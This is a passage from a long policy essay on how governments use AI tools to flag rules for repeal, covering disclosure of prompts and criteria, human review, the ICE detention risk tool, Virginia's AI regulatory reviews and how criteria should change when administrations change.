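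Their advice works well for the technical choices in a tool. Two wordings with the same meaning are equivalent, so differences between their results count as noise. If the law settles what a term means, other readings are worse and the examiner should leave them out. If nobody knows whether the model reads old legal prose correctly, the examiner should report the comparison as exploratory. Rival definitions of "outdated" are harder to fit into this scheme because they often address different questions about a rule. No measurement will establish that one definition is more valid than another, so averaging their results makes little sense. The overlap between the lists they produce shows how much depends on the choice of definition.

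The examiner can still guard against strange alternative definitions. Where possible, Steegen et al. took theirs from earlier papers by the researchers whose study they were checking, which made it hard for those researchers to call them unreasonable. For a public tool, the definitions can come from the city's own ordinances, past clean-up bills, the practice of neighbouring cities and the arguments of councillors who voted the other way. If a definition has no such source, a named person should at least be willing to defend it in public.

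The office and its critics should agree on the list of rival criteria before anyone sees the results, and the examiner should report every comparison, including those that favor the tool. Agreeing in advance also guards against the office choosing rivals that barely differ from its own criteria. An office that compares a 20-year age limit with a 19-year one will find a large overlap but learn nothing about whether age was the right test.

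## Publishing the criteria and making human review count

The invented health department has compared its two definitions of "outdated" and knows that the choice between them changes the verdict on 250 of its 1,000 rules. The council doesn't know this, and neither do the restaurant owners, street vendors and patients whom the rules affect. The department's stance stays hidden unless these people can find it, before the council votes, in a document detailed enough for them to object to it.

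### What to disclose

The department should publish the prompt itself, since a summary can omit a decisive word. For a predictive tool, it should instead publish the target and the records used to estimate it. It should also publish its definitions of the disputed words, the cut-off, the default, the name of whoever approved each of these, and the results under at least one rival definition. The department will probably be most reluctant to publish the names and the rival results, but without them readers can't tell that anyone had a choice or whom to ask about it.

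The whole record could fit on a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find outdated health rules for a repeal bill |
| Prompt | "Read this rule. Answer yes if the problem it addressed has largely disappeared, and no otherwise. Give your reason in one sentence." |
| Information given to the model | The text of each rule, without inspection or illness records |
| Definition | As in the prompt; "largely" has no further definition |
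| Cut-off | None; a single yes flags the rule |
| Default | Flagged rules go into the bill unless a reviewer objects |
| Approved by | Definition: the health director. Default: the deputy director. Wording of the prompt: a data analyst. The council has approved none of these |
| Results | 200 of 1,000 rules flagged; an identical second run changed 40 verdicts |
| Rival definition | "Requires a method or technology that few people still use": 150 rules flagged, 50 of them also on the first list |
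| Rules that depend on the choice | Separate smoking tables (flagged only under the department's definition); weekly fax of fridge temperatures (flagged only under the rival) |

A restaurant owner tired of faxing fridge temperatures could learn from this page that the fax rule remains because of a definition, and could ask the council to choose the other definition. A patients' group could ask why the model had no illness records. The approval line might embarrass the department, but the department can fix that by asking the council. Most of the other entries come from tests that a careful office would run anyway.

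### Policy made by coding or buying a tool

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that when programmers change a rule while translating it into code, often by accident, American agencies end up with a new rule that skipped notice and comment, the usual public procedure for making binding rules. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system that Colorado used to decide who qualified for public benefits. One of these rules denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorized.

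Citron thinks such a change can count as a new rule even if nobody intended one, because courts look at what an agency does. She cites an appeals court that treated a policy statement as a rule because the agency had followed it in about 292 of 300 cases. By that reasoning, a prompt that an office applies to every case could be a rule too.

Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, make a similar argument about machine-learning tools that agencies buy. Purchasing law aims to secure a good price and fair competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. Nobody has to ask whether the vendor's target suits the public. In 2002, for example, the US Department of Agriculture relied on a fraud-detection system when it barred several grocery stores from accepting food stamps. The stores served mainly Muslim East African families. The system flagged patterns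 such as large purchases minutes apart and bills for whole-dollar amounts. A reporter found ordinary explanations: women often shopped in groups of two or three, families without cars bought in bulk, and customers ordered meat by the dollar instead of the pound. The stores' customers could have explained this if the department had asked. Mulligan and Bamberger regard the decision to judge all shoppers by one model as a policy choice.

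Most government AI comes from outside vendors, according to Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024), who studied purchasing in US cities. Some of it may not go through the usual bidding process, as Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* points out. Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat value-laden design choices as policymaking, which would require agencies to get expert advice, give reasons and let the public take part. Mulligan and Bamberger also call for "contestable design", meaning tools that show users the values built into them and let users challenge them.

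This argument has legal limits. Federal law exempts grants, benefits and contracts from notice and comment. Congress and the agencies have overridden the exemption for programmes such as Medicaid and food stamps, but it would probably cover the veterans' contracts and the humanities grants. The tax agency has called its predictive models "internal enforcement policy" that requires no public feedback. A tool like HUD's is hard to challenge because notice and comment comes later, with the repeal itself. Citron's argument is therefore most convincing where the software determines what someone receives. For tools that draw up lists, a legislature or council would probably have to require disclosure.

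*The Automated Administrative State*, a later article, goes beyond procedure and argues that an agency weakens its claim to power when it leaves judgment to software. Legislatures give agencies great power because agencies are supposed to respond expertly to changing conditions.

### What the existing channels reveal

| Channel | When the public sees it | What it can reveal | What is usually missing |
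|---|---|---|---|
| US agency AI inventory | Yearly | That a tool exists, and its purpose | The prompt, definitions and default |
| UK algorithmic transparency record | Once the department publishes it | Who is responsible, and how the tool fits into the decision | Results under rival definitions |
| Impact assessment | If the agency releases it | Expected effects and safeguards | Everything, if the agency withholds it |
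| Freedom-of-information request | Months later, often after a lawsuit | The actual instructions | Whatever falls under an exemption |
| Public comment | Before a rule changes | The agency's reasons for the change | How it picked that rule |

An inventory is useful for finding out what to ask about, but only if it lists the tool, and HUD's omits SweetREX.

UK central government departments must publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The standard template covers the responsible official, the role of human reviewers and the route for appeals, which makes it the closest of the five to the health department's page. But a register can describe a reviewer's formal powers without showing how the job works in practice. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The entry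 stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the entry could not show whether caseworkers were short of time, or how they felt about writing a justification for quality-assurance staff each time they departed from the tool's advice.

US agencies must complete an impact assessment before they use "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health, safety or rights. They don't always publish it. In March 2026, PEER, which represents public employees who work on the environment, and another group asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for records on its use of AI in assessing chemicals. The EPA identified its final impact assessments as relevant but withheld them as internal deliberation, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to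 Release Impact Assessments* (2026). The EPA also said it had no records in 13 other categories, including general rules on AI. In September, PEER appealed the decision to withhold the assessments.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce the most revealing documents, as they did at HUD, but they usually fail. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states about six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve, so they could not have disclosed their criteria even if they had been willing to.

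Sometimes an unrelated law forces an agency to disclose its plans for AI. In 2026, HUD gave notice that it would change a system of records and add AI features to summarise cases and suggest email replies. It had to give notice because the system holds personal data. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could therefore object to a specific plan in May. The same duty would not apply to a tool that recommends which housing regulations to delete, because that tool needs no personal data.

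### The disputes over AI in federal rulemaking

In June and July 2025, Democracy Forward, the nonprofit that obtained the HUD guide, asked HUD, the White House budget office, the personnel office and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing, for records on AI and deregulation. It sued them that autumn because they had missed the legal deadlines. FedScoop's *Lawsuit seeks agency details on AI’s role in Trump’s deregulation push* describes an email the group had already found. The email, sent to other agencies, said that GSA had rescinded or revised more than 36 policies, affecting 100,286 words, and invited them to do the same with a playbook and a template spreadsheet.

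A separate suit against HUD and the State Department concerns requests that go back to March 2025. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* adds that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to find guidance documents that do not fit the administration's agenda, and that the department has not disclosed how it prompts the software. If the plaintiff's account is accurate, the criterion is agreement with current leaders, which is purely a policy stance, and the prompt would show how the department tests for it.

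The lawsuits may have had some effect, since some records came out after them. FedScoop was reporting on HUD's instructions by May 2026, but HUD still withheld the prompts. People had no chance to object to the criteria while staff were applying them.

A second dispute is about software that reads public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a Bloomberg report, says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by category and sentiment. MeriTalk reported that Democracy Forward was also concerned about a personnel office proposal to have AI analyse comments on the civil service. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*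 (Newhouse, 2026) describes mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

Former officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn rules made this way, because an agency has to show reasoned decision-making and generally cannot know how an AI system reached its conclusion. That seems too pessimistic if staff read the comments behind each category and write the reasons themselves, since a court reviews the agency's reasons. The danger is greater when an important comment never reaches a person. In its pitch to HUD, DOGE estimated that SweetREX would cut the time needed to analyze and review more than 100,000 comments from about 36 hours to 2.4 hours, which is enough time for one person to read 144 comments at one a minute.

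The categories also determine which objections officials notice. A tenant might write that HUD should ask whether a rule protects anyone rather than whether a statute requires it. Software that sorts comments by support and opposition would count the tenant as one more opponent, and the total would not show that the objection was to the criterion.

### The case for secrecy

Companies that build tools for governments want to protect their trade secrets, and federal records law allows for this. HUD's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page explains that agencies must release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Citron accepts that the trade-secret exemption might cover code that vendors wrote for the benefit systems in Texas and California, but not the tables of rules that Colorado's own staff built. Texas refused a request on different grounds, saying that releasing its system's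 data model would expose confidential client information. Citron replies that a system's rules contain no client details.

Trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide a criterion. A city can publish the target, the cut-off and the default while the vendor keeps its code private, and it can insist on this before signing the contract. If officials wrote the prompt for a general-purpose model, the prompt is not the vendor's trade secret.

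The worry that people will game published criteria is more serious. If the Department of Agriculture had announced that whole-dollar purchases looked suspicious, dishonest shopkeepers could have added a few cents to each bill. Contractors who know that "direct patient care" protects a contract can put the phrase on the first page. The worry hardly applies to tools that review rules, because a regulation can't rewrite itself to avoid deletion. For fraud detection, an agency could publish what it is trying to predict, how high the score must be and how often it is wrong, and show the list of warning signs only to an independent examiner. The examiner should consult people who know the communities involved, so that legitimate purchases like the goat aren't mistaken for fraud again.

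HUD and the EPA relied on the protection for internal deliberation. Staff give franker advice when they don't expect it to become public, and an analyst should be free to try many bad prompts in private. An independent examiner may still need to see those drafts to check whether every correction made the list longer. But once the office runs a prompt on real cases, the prompt is no longer just advice about what the rule should be. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that the protection does not cover final opinions explaining decisions an agency has already made. Under Justice Department guidelines that HUD (2026) quotes in its annual report on records requests, agencies should also confirm that they considered whether release would cause foreseeable harm.

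HUD can reasonably answer that its tool only made recommendations before officials decided, and that the exemption protects such recommendations. It is unclear whether a court would accept this argument for a prompt. An agency can also use the claim that people make the decisions to argue that a tool's output is not a "principal basis" for anything and needs no impact assessment. An agency that relies on this claim to avoid disclosure should have to show that its reviewers really do decide.

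### Testing the claim that a human decides

The permit office's lawyer reviews 212 flagged rules and has the final word on each. Whether she decides anything important depends on how the office has arranged her work.

**Can she reject the criterion, or only its application?** If she thinks 20 years is a bad test, she has nowhere to record it. Colorado's caseworkers were in a similar position. They reviewed and finalized the system's decisions, yet it made hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Citron's evidence suggests that many caseworkers noticed the errors, although she attributes the mistakes largely to "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of checking it. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. But the caseworkers could not correct the rules, and the one on cancer patients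 stayed in place for about two years after a newspaper reported the problem. A reviewer may not even know that a criterion exists. The humanities endowment's chairman, for example, had not heard that ChatGPT was involved.

If the reviewer sees only the cases that the tool flagged, she can shorten the list but not add to it. She doesn't need to read all 688 unflagged rules. If she checks a random sample of 100 and finds no mistakes, she can be fairly confident that fewer than about 3% of them, or some 20 rules, were wrongly left out.

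If she works full-time for three weeks, she has about 34 minutes for each flagged rule. That may be enough to read the rule and its history, but not to ask the neighbours about it. If the office also expects her to do her normal job, she may have five minutes per rule.

Like HUD's reviewers, the office's reviewer has to write more to keep a rule than to delete it. The office could ask for a one-sentence reason for every decision, and have a colleague check as many decisions that accept the tool's recommendation as decisions that reject it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also says that overriding the tool should not hurt the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they finish.

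### What studies of reviewers have found

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide this oversight, and that the policies can create a false sense of security, which lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

Later evidence weakens the claim that people simply obey the computer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, covers a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The two figures aren't comparable, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have agreed with it already. Several recent studies also found that people often override AI. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to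 a risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Overriding a tool is not necessarily an improvement. In a 2024 study of sentencing, a defendant's race, age, marital status and employment all helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice. A 2025 study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked, while others did worse. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone, and the score affected Black and white defendants differently. (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same experiment as showing no gain in accuracy.)

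Most of this research comes from courts and laboratories, where researchers can often compare a prediction with what happened later. No later event will show whether a rule was "outdated", so these studies provide little evidence of how well reviewers handle a disputed criterion. Evidence from offices that use such tools is also scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of real decisions, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed systems exist.

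An office can collect some evidence itself on whether human review works. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. That rate is easy to count but hard to interpret, since a reviewer who rejects 2% of the flags may be approving the rest without checking them, or may be catching every error of a tool that is wrong 2% of the time. Planting errors is a better test. Suppose the permit office adds 20 rules that do not meet the criterion to the lawyer's list, and she catches six. This suggests that her review stops about 30% of such mistakes, though with only 20 planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. At 30%, if the tool itself made 40 mistakes, about 28 would reach the council. The office must remove the planted rules afterwards, and should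 tell her beforehand that the list may contain some.

This test takes the criterion as given, but Green's alternative does not. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using it at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, then obtain democratic approval after public review.

One objection to public approval is that elected bodies approve many things they have not read, as the 362-page bill in San Francisco suggests. It would also be slow for small tools that nobody disputes, such as one that finds broken cross-references. A council could reserve the full procedure for tools whose flags lead to action by default, and vote on a one-page record with the results of the planted-error test attached. The lawyer's objections to the 20-year test would then go to whoever the record names as its approver, who would have to answer in writing by a deadline.

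## When the people in charge change

The health department's one-page record names the director who approved its definition of "outdated". If a new mayor replaces that director, the tool will keep applying the old definition until someone changes it, and the new mayor may not know it exists. If the department never published the record, the mayor could also change the definition without the public noticing.

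While the people who chose a criterion are in charge, its results tend to match what they want, so the criterion can look like a plain description of the cases. Leaders with other aims would find the same list odd. In the invented permit office, a mayor who campaigned for neighbours' rights would ask who had put the demolition notice on her repeal list.

### A new government, a new agency or a new model

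After an election, the agency, its statutes and its records usually stay the same, but the person who approved the policy choices no longer holds office. The successor has to decide which of those choices to keep.

When an agency copies another agency's tool, it adopts policy choices that nobody with authority there has ever made. This could happen often, since federal officials have already invited other agencies to reuse a playbook and a template spreadsheet for cutting policies. Suppose a neighbouring town borrows the permit office's prompt. The town reissued its whole code in 2010, so every rule is dated 2010 and the 20-year test flags nothing. Staff would notice this within minutes, but they are less likely to notice that the phrase "modern permitting practice" comes from another city and that their own council has never said which practices it prefers.

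A new vendor or model version can change the list of flagged rules even when no official has changed anything. Suppose the permit office's supplier replaces its model. The old model flagged 212 of the 900 rules, and the new one, given the same prompt, flags 240, of which 170 were on the old list. That means 42 rules were dropped and 70 were added, for a total of 112 changed verdicts. If two runs of the old model differ on only 30 rules, most of the change comes from how the new model interprets the prompt. The new interpretation may be better, but nobody in the city chose either one. Because suppliers retire old models, the office has to make this comparison before the switch and keep the old results.

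### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a risk assessment tool after a new administration took office, and people outside the agency learned of it only later. When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer often has to decide whether to hold that person until an immigration judge takes up the case. Since 2013, officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, which adds up points for facts such as how the person entered the country. It rates the risk of flight and the danger to the public as low, medium or high, then recommends what to do.

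In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a 2020 decision in a lawsuit over detention in New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein recounts the plaintiffs' allegations about how the tool changed. It could at first recommend release on a promise to appear, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed release on bond in 2015, under President Obama, and release on a promise to appear in mid-2017, under President Trump, which left detention without bond as the only recommendation besides referral to a supervisor.

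ICE explained the change to its own staff in a message to field offices on 6 June 2017, announcing that all the tool's recommendations "will now be compliant" with the new president's executive orders on immigration, according to *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* (2020), a brief by the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, who represented the detainees. The public learned of the change about a year later through Reuters. Above the Law (2018) relays the Reuters account, in which an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation and noted that staff could override the tool.

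ICE also appears to have changed the scoring. Before June 2017, people who had entered unlawfully after 2014 received 14 points, those who had entered earlier received none, and those with an unknown entry date received one. Afterwards, all three groups received 14. A total of 10 was enough for a "high risk" rating, so the change would have moved a man who crossed the border in 2005 and had no other points from low risk to high. This account comes from the plaintiffs' analysis of a scoring table that ICE handed over during the lawsuit, more than two years after the Reuters story.

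The scoring change is the more misleading of the two, because an officer who reads "high risk" will take it as a finding about the person, while one who sees a tool that only ever recommends detention may work out that this is a policy. Data on whether earlier arrivals skip their hearings could have justified the new points, but the message to field offices cited executive orders instead.

Newsday reports figures from a later ruling by Hellerstein for everyone the New York office decided on. The presidents are added here.

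| Period | President | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | Obama, then Trump from January 2017 | About 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Trump | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | Biden, then Trump from January 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Among people the government rated low risk, the share released fell from about 47% to 3% after June 2017, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The Intercept (2020) reported that between 2013 and 2017 the original tool had already recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people.

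It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the software. The plaintiffs alleged that the New York office had also adopted a blanket policy of refusing release, which ICE denied. According to the complaint from the ACLU's New York affiliate, the office treated a recommendation to detain as effectively binding. Above the Law blamed the altered tool for a tripling of detentions in 2017, but that claim is too strong because the government was changing whom it arrested at the same time. Since ICE altered the tool nationwide, comparing New York with offices not alleged to have such a policy would help separate the effect of the software from that of any blanket policy.

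The last row of the table covers almost three years under President Biden. Releases did not recover in that time, so the change of president did not undo what the office had started doing under his predecessor. It is unclear whether ICE had restored the release recommendation by then, so the software may not have been responsible.

### Five years of litigation over a baseline

At the end of March 2020, Hellerstein ordered ICE's New York office to stop using any detention practices "more stringent or onerous" than those in place before 6 June 2017. ICE asked him to replace this order with one that barred the office from denying release without reviewing each case. He refused, calling the agency's wording "useless" because it did not identify the conduct that had to stop.

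Obeying the order required knowing what the practices were before June 2017. An ICE official testified that November that, as far as she knew, the office had not tried to identify any stricter ones. It had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, and it was still using the altered tool. Nobody was assigned to review the worksheets. NYCLU asked the judge to make the office return to the old version of the tool.

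The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to train its officers, write down its reasoning and report on its decisions every quarter (Documented, *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities*, 2022). The settlement covered only people arrested by the New York office who had not yet had a bond hearing. The plaintiffs later drew their evidence from the quarterly reports. By their count, the office released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project).

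In 2025, Hellerstein found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way" since the settlement. He ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Written reasons and quarterly figures had helped by making the practice visible, but they had not changed it.

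### What became of Virginia's AI reviews

Virginia governors cannot serve consecutive terms, so everyone involved in Glenn Youngkin's regulatory programme knew when the handover would come. In March 2025, two supporters of the programme, Bull and McLaughlin, warned that relying on executive orders left its results at risk and called for legislation to make the regulatory office permanent. The legislature had not made the office permanent by the time Youngkin left.

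On 16 January 2026, the day before the inauguration, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management published its final report and urged the next administration to keep the office and continue the AI reviews. The vendor's tool had scanned every guidance document on the state's regulatory website and usually suggested cutting 10% to 50% of the text. Many agencies said they had run out of time to act on the suggestions. The office thought accepting them could remove another 20% of the words.

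Abigail Spanberger's first order as governor gave agencies a different task. They had 90 days to identify changes in budgets, regulations or policy that would reduce costs for Virginians in areas such as housing, health care, energy and groceries (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Spanberger Signs Day One Executive Orders to Make Virginia More Affordable*, 2026). Another order that day called for a review of rules that hinder housing.

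Youngkin's and Spanberger's criteria would both flag a permit step that raises the price of a house and protects nobody. They differ on rules that lower one person's costs by giving someone else a duty. The Office of the Governor of Virginia's *100 Days Report* (2026) lists a $35 cap on what patients pay for insulin and better protections for renters among Spanberger's achievements. If an agency had imposed these by regulation, they would have added requirements to Youngkin's count. A tool that searches for "burdensome" rules would therefore need new instructions under Spanberger, even if both governors were happy with the word.

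The old instructions stayed in force for more than five months. Spanberger did not sign the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 17* (2026) until 30 June, and it took effect the next day. It rescinds Youngkin's order on AI reviews, his 25% target, the guide to counting requirements, the manual on costs and benefits, and all guidance on the AI pilot. It refers to the "former" Office of Regulatory Management, so the office had evidently closed. The state's planning and budget department still analyses new proposals.

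The status of the tool itself is less clear. Reason reported that Youngkin's office had hired Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded in December 2024, to run the pilot. Spanberger withdrew the instruction to use AI but did not forbid agencies to use it, and her order does not mention Vulcan's contract or the suggestions agencies already have. An agency could still be working through a list that the software produced under the old criteria. The new procedures apply to proposals already in progress, but they do not require an agency to disclose that a proposal began with the AI tool.

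Spanberger's replacement policy keeps parts of Youngkin's, including the principle that regulation should intrude as little as possible and the rule that agencies post their regulations and guidance online. Agencies must still review each regulation every four years and consider whether it is still needed, what complaints it has drawn, how complex it is, whether it overlaps with other law, and how far technology or the economy has changed since the last review. Her policy sets no numerical target. Youngkin's former staff could fairly object that agencies used to rubber-stamp these reviews, and that Spanberger has removed the office that pressed them to do better. She does require a public comment period and a published report on each review, though similar duties existed on paper before.

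This handover was better than ICE's in one important respect, because anyone can read which documents the governor withdrew and what replaced them. But it was slow, and she gave no reasons in the order for ending the AI reviews. Later, in October, she rescinded Youngkin's Executive Order 30, which had set standards for the state's own use of AI, but left some of those standards in place until new ones were ready, according to All Virginia News' *Spanberger’s EO 22 Rewrites Virginia’s Data-Center Rules Without Declaring a Moratorium* (2026). Keeping old standards in the meantime avoids a gap, which makes sense for safeguards, but it would prolong the problem when the new government disagrees with a criterion.

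### How freely new leaders may change a criterion

Voters replace a government partly because they want different policies, so new leaders don't need permission to prefer a different criterion. But in the United States, federal agencies must give reasons for the change.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Under President Carter, the federal car-safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Under President Reagan, it dropped the requirement because carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled that this decision was arbitrary. Even if the belts would have done little good, the agency had not explained why it did not require airbags instead. Justice Rehnquist, writing separately for four justices, added that a change of administration is a perfectly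 reasonable ground for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its programmes, within the limits Congress has set.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) clarified how much an agency has to explain when it changes policy. The broadcasting regulator had tolerated isolated swear words on television and then decided to punish them. The Court held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position. The new policy must be lawful and have good reasons behind it, but the agency does not have to prove that it is better than the old one. The agency owes a more detailed explanation when the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or when people have relied heavily on the old policy.

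Reliance was decisive in 2020, when the Court set aside the first Trump administration's attempt to end a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the country as children. The government could end the programme, but it had not properly considered the people who had built their lives around it. A separate limit is that the government must give fair notice of what its rules forbid. When the broadcasting case returned to the Court in 2012, the justices threw out the regulator's findings because the broadcasters could not have known at the time that a brief lapse would break the rules.

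ICE's tool fits these rules badly because an agency that denies any change cannot show that it knows it is changing position. Hellerstein wrote of ICE's "persistent denial". In September 2026, a court in Manhattan applied the same duty to another ICE policy. *US judge in NY indefinitely blocks ICE from making arrests* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel threw out a 2025 policy that widely permitted arrests at immigration courts. Under Biden, officers could make such arrests only in exceptional circumstances. Castel found that ICE had not explained why it was better to give officers complete discretion without guidance.

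The duty has gaps. It binds agencies, and the president is not an agency, so a president may change an executive order without giving reasons. Courts usually wait for a final decision, and an agency can argue that a new prompt or scoring table is only an internal step towards one. States have their own rules, and Spanberger's order gives nobody a right to sue if an agency fails to follow it. People also cannot rely on a criterion, or complain that it has changed, if they never knew about it. Leaders who keep their criteria secret may later regret making it easier for their successors to change them quietly.

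Some officials will object that a duty to explain favours the existing policy, even if nobody ever justified it. *Fox* largely answers this, because it does not require officials to show that the new policy is better than the old one. A page of honest reasons would often be enough, and one of them could be that the new government weighs the interests differently.

### A handover procedure

Suppose the invented city's mayor had lost an election before the council voted on the permit office's 212 flagged rules. Her successor could proceed as follows.

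1. List every criterion, including the default, the cut-off and any word that the model has to interpret, with the name of whoever approved it. Record the model version as well.
2. Sort the criteria into those fixed by law, those that express a policy and those that are technical, as in the table below.
3. Pause the flags that nobody has acted on yet. The 212 rules stay in force and out of the bill for the time being.
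4. Have the new mayor approve or replace each policy criterion, after seeing a few cases that depend on it.
5. Rerun the pending cases, including those that the old criterion did not flag.
6. Publish the change with the old wording, the new wording, the reasons and the number of verdicts that changed.
7. Set a date on which the criteria lapse unless someone with authority renews them.

| Criterion in the permit office | Kind | What happens at the handover |
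|---|---|---|
| Rules that state law requires stay off the list | Fixed by law | A lawyer confirms that the law is still the same |
| No amendment in the past 20 years | Policy | The new mayor keeps or replaces it |
| Inconsistent with "modern permitting practice" | Policy, undefined | The new mayor defines it or drops it |
| Flagged rules go into the bill unless a reviewer objects | Policy | The new mayor keeps or reverses it |
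| Renumbering a rule does not count as amending it | Technical in form, but it may move dozens of rules | The analyst counts those rules and tells the mayor |
| The model reads one rule at a time | Technical, if the results stay the same when it reads several | The analyst tests this |

If the successor decides that a rule is outdated when nobody has applied it in five years, the demolition notice rule comes off the list, because owners use it every week. A 2015 rule on parking for a scooter-hire scheme that has since closed would go on it. That rule was too recent to be flagged under the old test, so the office would miss it if it rechecked only the 212 flagged rules.

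For the last step, Spanberger's order is a reasonable model. It expires on 30 June 2030, more than five months after her term ends. The next governor will inherit her criteria but will have to decide what to do with them by that date.

The third step, pausing, is the most disputable. It delays work that may be urgent, and staff who dislike a new government could use a long review to obstruct it. Outgoing officials who expect a pause may rush their flags through beforehand. With some tools, a pause even harms the people it is meant to protect. If ICE had stopped using its tool while officers kept detaining everyone by habit, nobody would have been released sooner.

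The reasoning behind a cut-off can help here. Let *q* be the probability that the new principal will reject the criterion, L the loss from acting on a flag that the new principal would have rejected, and D the loss from delaying an action that the new principal would have approved. Pausing is better when *q* × L is greater than (1 − *q*) × D, which gives:

**pause when *q* > D / (D + L)**

If delaying a fire inspection is nine times as bad as making an unwanted one, the city should pause inspections only if the new mayor is more than 90% likely to reject the criterion. If losing a useful rule is four times as bad as keeping a useless one for another two months, the city should pause repeals when that probability is above 20%. For a mayor who campaigned against the old clean-up, it would be well above 20%. An office could pause for up to 60 days any actions that are hard to reverse and let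 the rest continue.

### Whose instructions the model follows

A language model cannot take account of a newly elected mayor unless someone mentions the change in the prompt. The developers' published rules on model behaviour determine whose instructions count, but they refer to roles in the software, not to public offices.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, calls those whose instructions Claude should give weight to "principals". They are Anthropic, then operators (the businesses or public bodies that build a service on the model), then users. Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar order, with OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of developers who build on the model, then those of users.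 Under both documents, instructions in a file the model reads have no authority of their own.

In practice, whoever can edit the prompt controls a public office's model. If that is still the old deputy director, or a contractor, the model will keep following the old policy, so a new mayor who wants control of the tool has to get control of the prompt. If the office has also trained a model on its past decisions, rewriting the prompt may not be enough, because the trained model can still reflect the former leaders' preferences.

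The two companies also have similar rules on contested politics. Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed by default, offer balanced information, avoid loaded terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It compares this reticence to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default, describe the significant positions fairly and never steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own.

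These rules work best in a conversation, where a model asked about rent control can lay out both sides. A model that must answer yes or no to "Is this rule outdated?" can't do that, and either answer may take a side. Refusing to answer wouldn't be neutral either, because it would block a clean-up that an elected mayor is entitled to order.

A civil servant in that position would apply the mayor's definition even if she disagreed with it, and would say so if there was none. A model should probably do the same. If it is given the 20-year test, it should apply the test exactly, even to rules it finds valuable. If it is given only "modern permitting practice", it should report that the verdict depends on what the phrase means. Both documents allow this. Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns while respecting the principal's decision, and OpenAI wants its models to consider an instruction's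 purpose and to ask when it is unclear. But nobody is there to answer the model's questions when software submits 900 rules overnight, so the office has to let the model answer "depends on the definition" and then read those cases.

Asking for definitions of contestable words gives the model some influence of its own, since it decides which words are contestable. It might ask what "burdensome" means but not ask about "discriminatory". An examiner can check for this uneven treatment by giving the model prompts with equally vague terms from opposite political camps and counting how often it asks for definitions of each camp's terms.

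### What "unbiased AI" rules require of vendors

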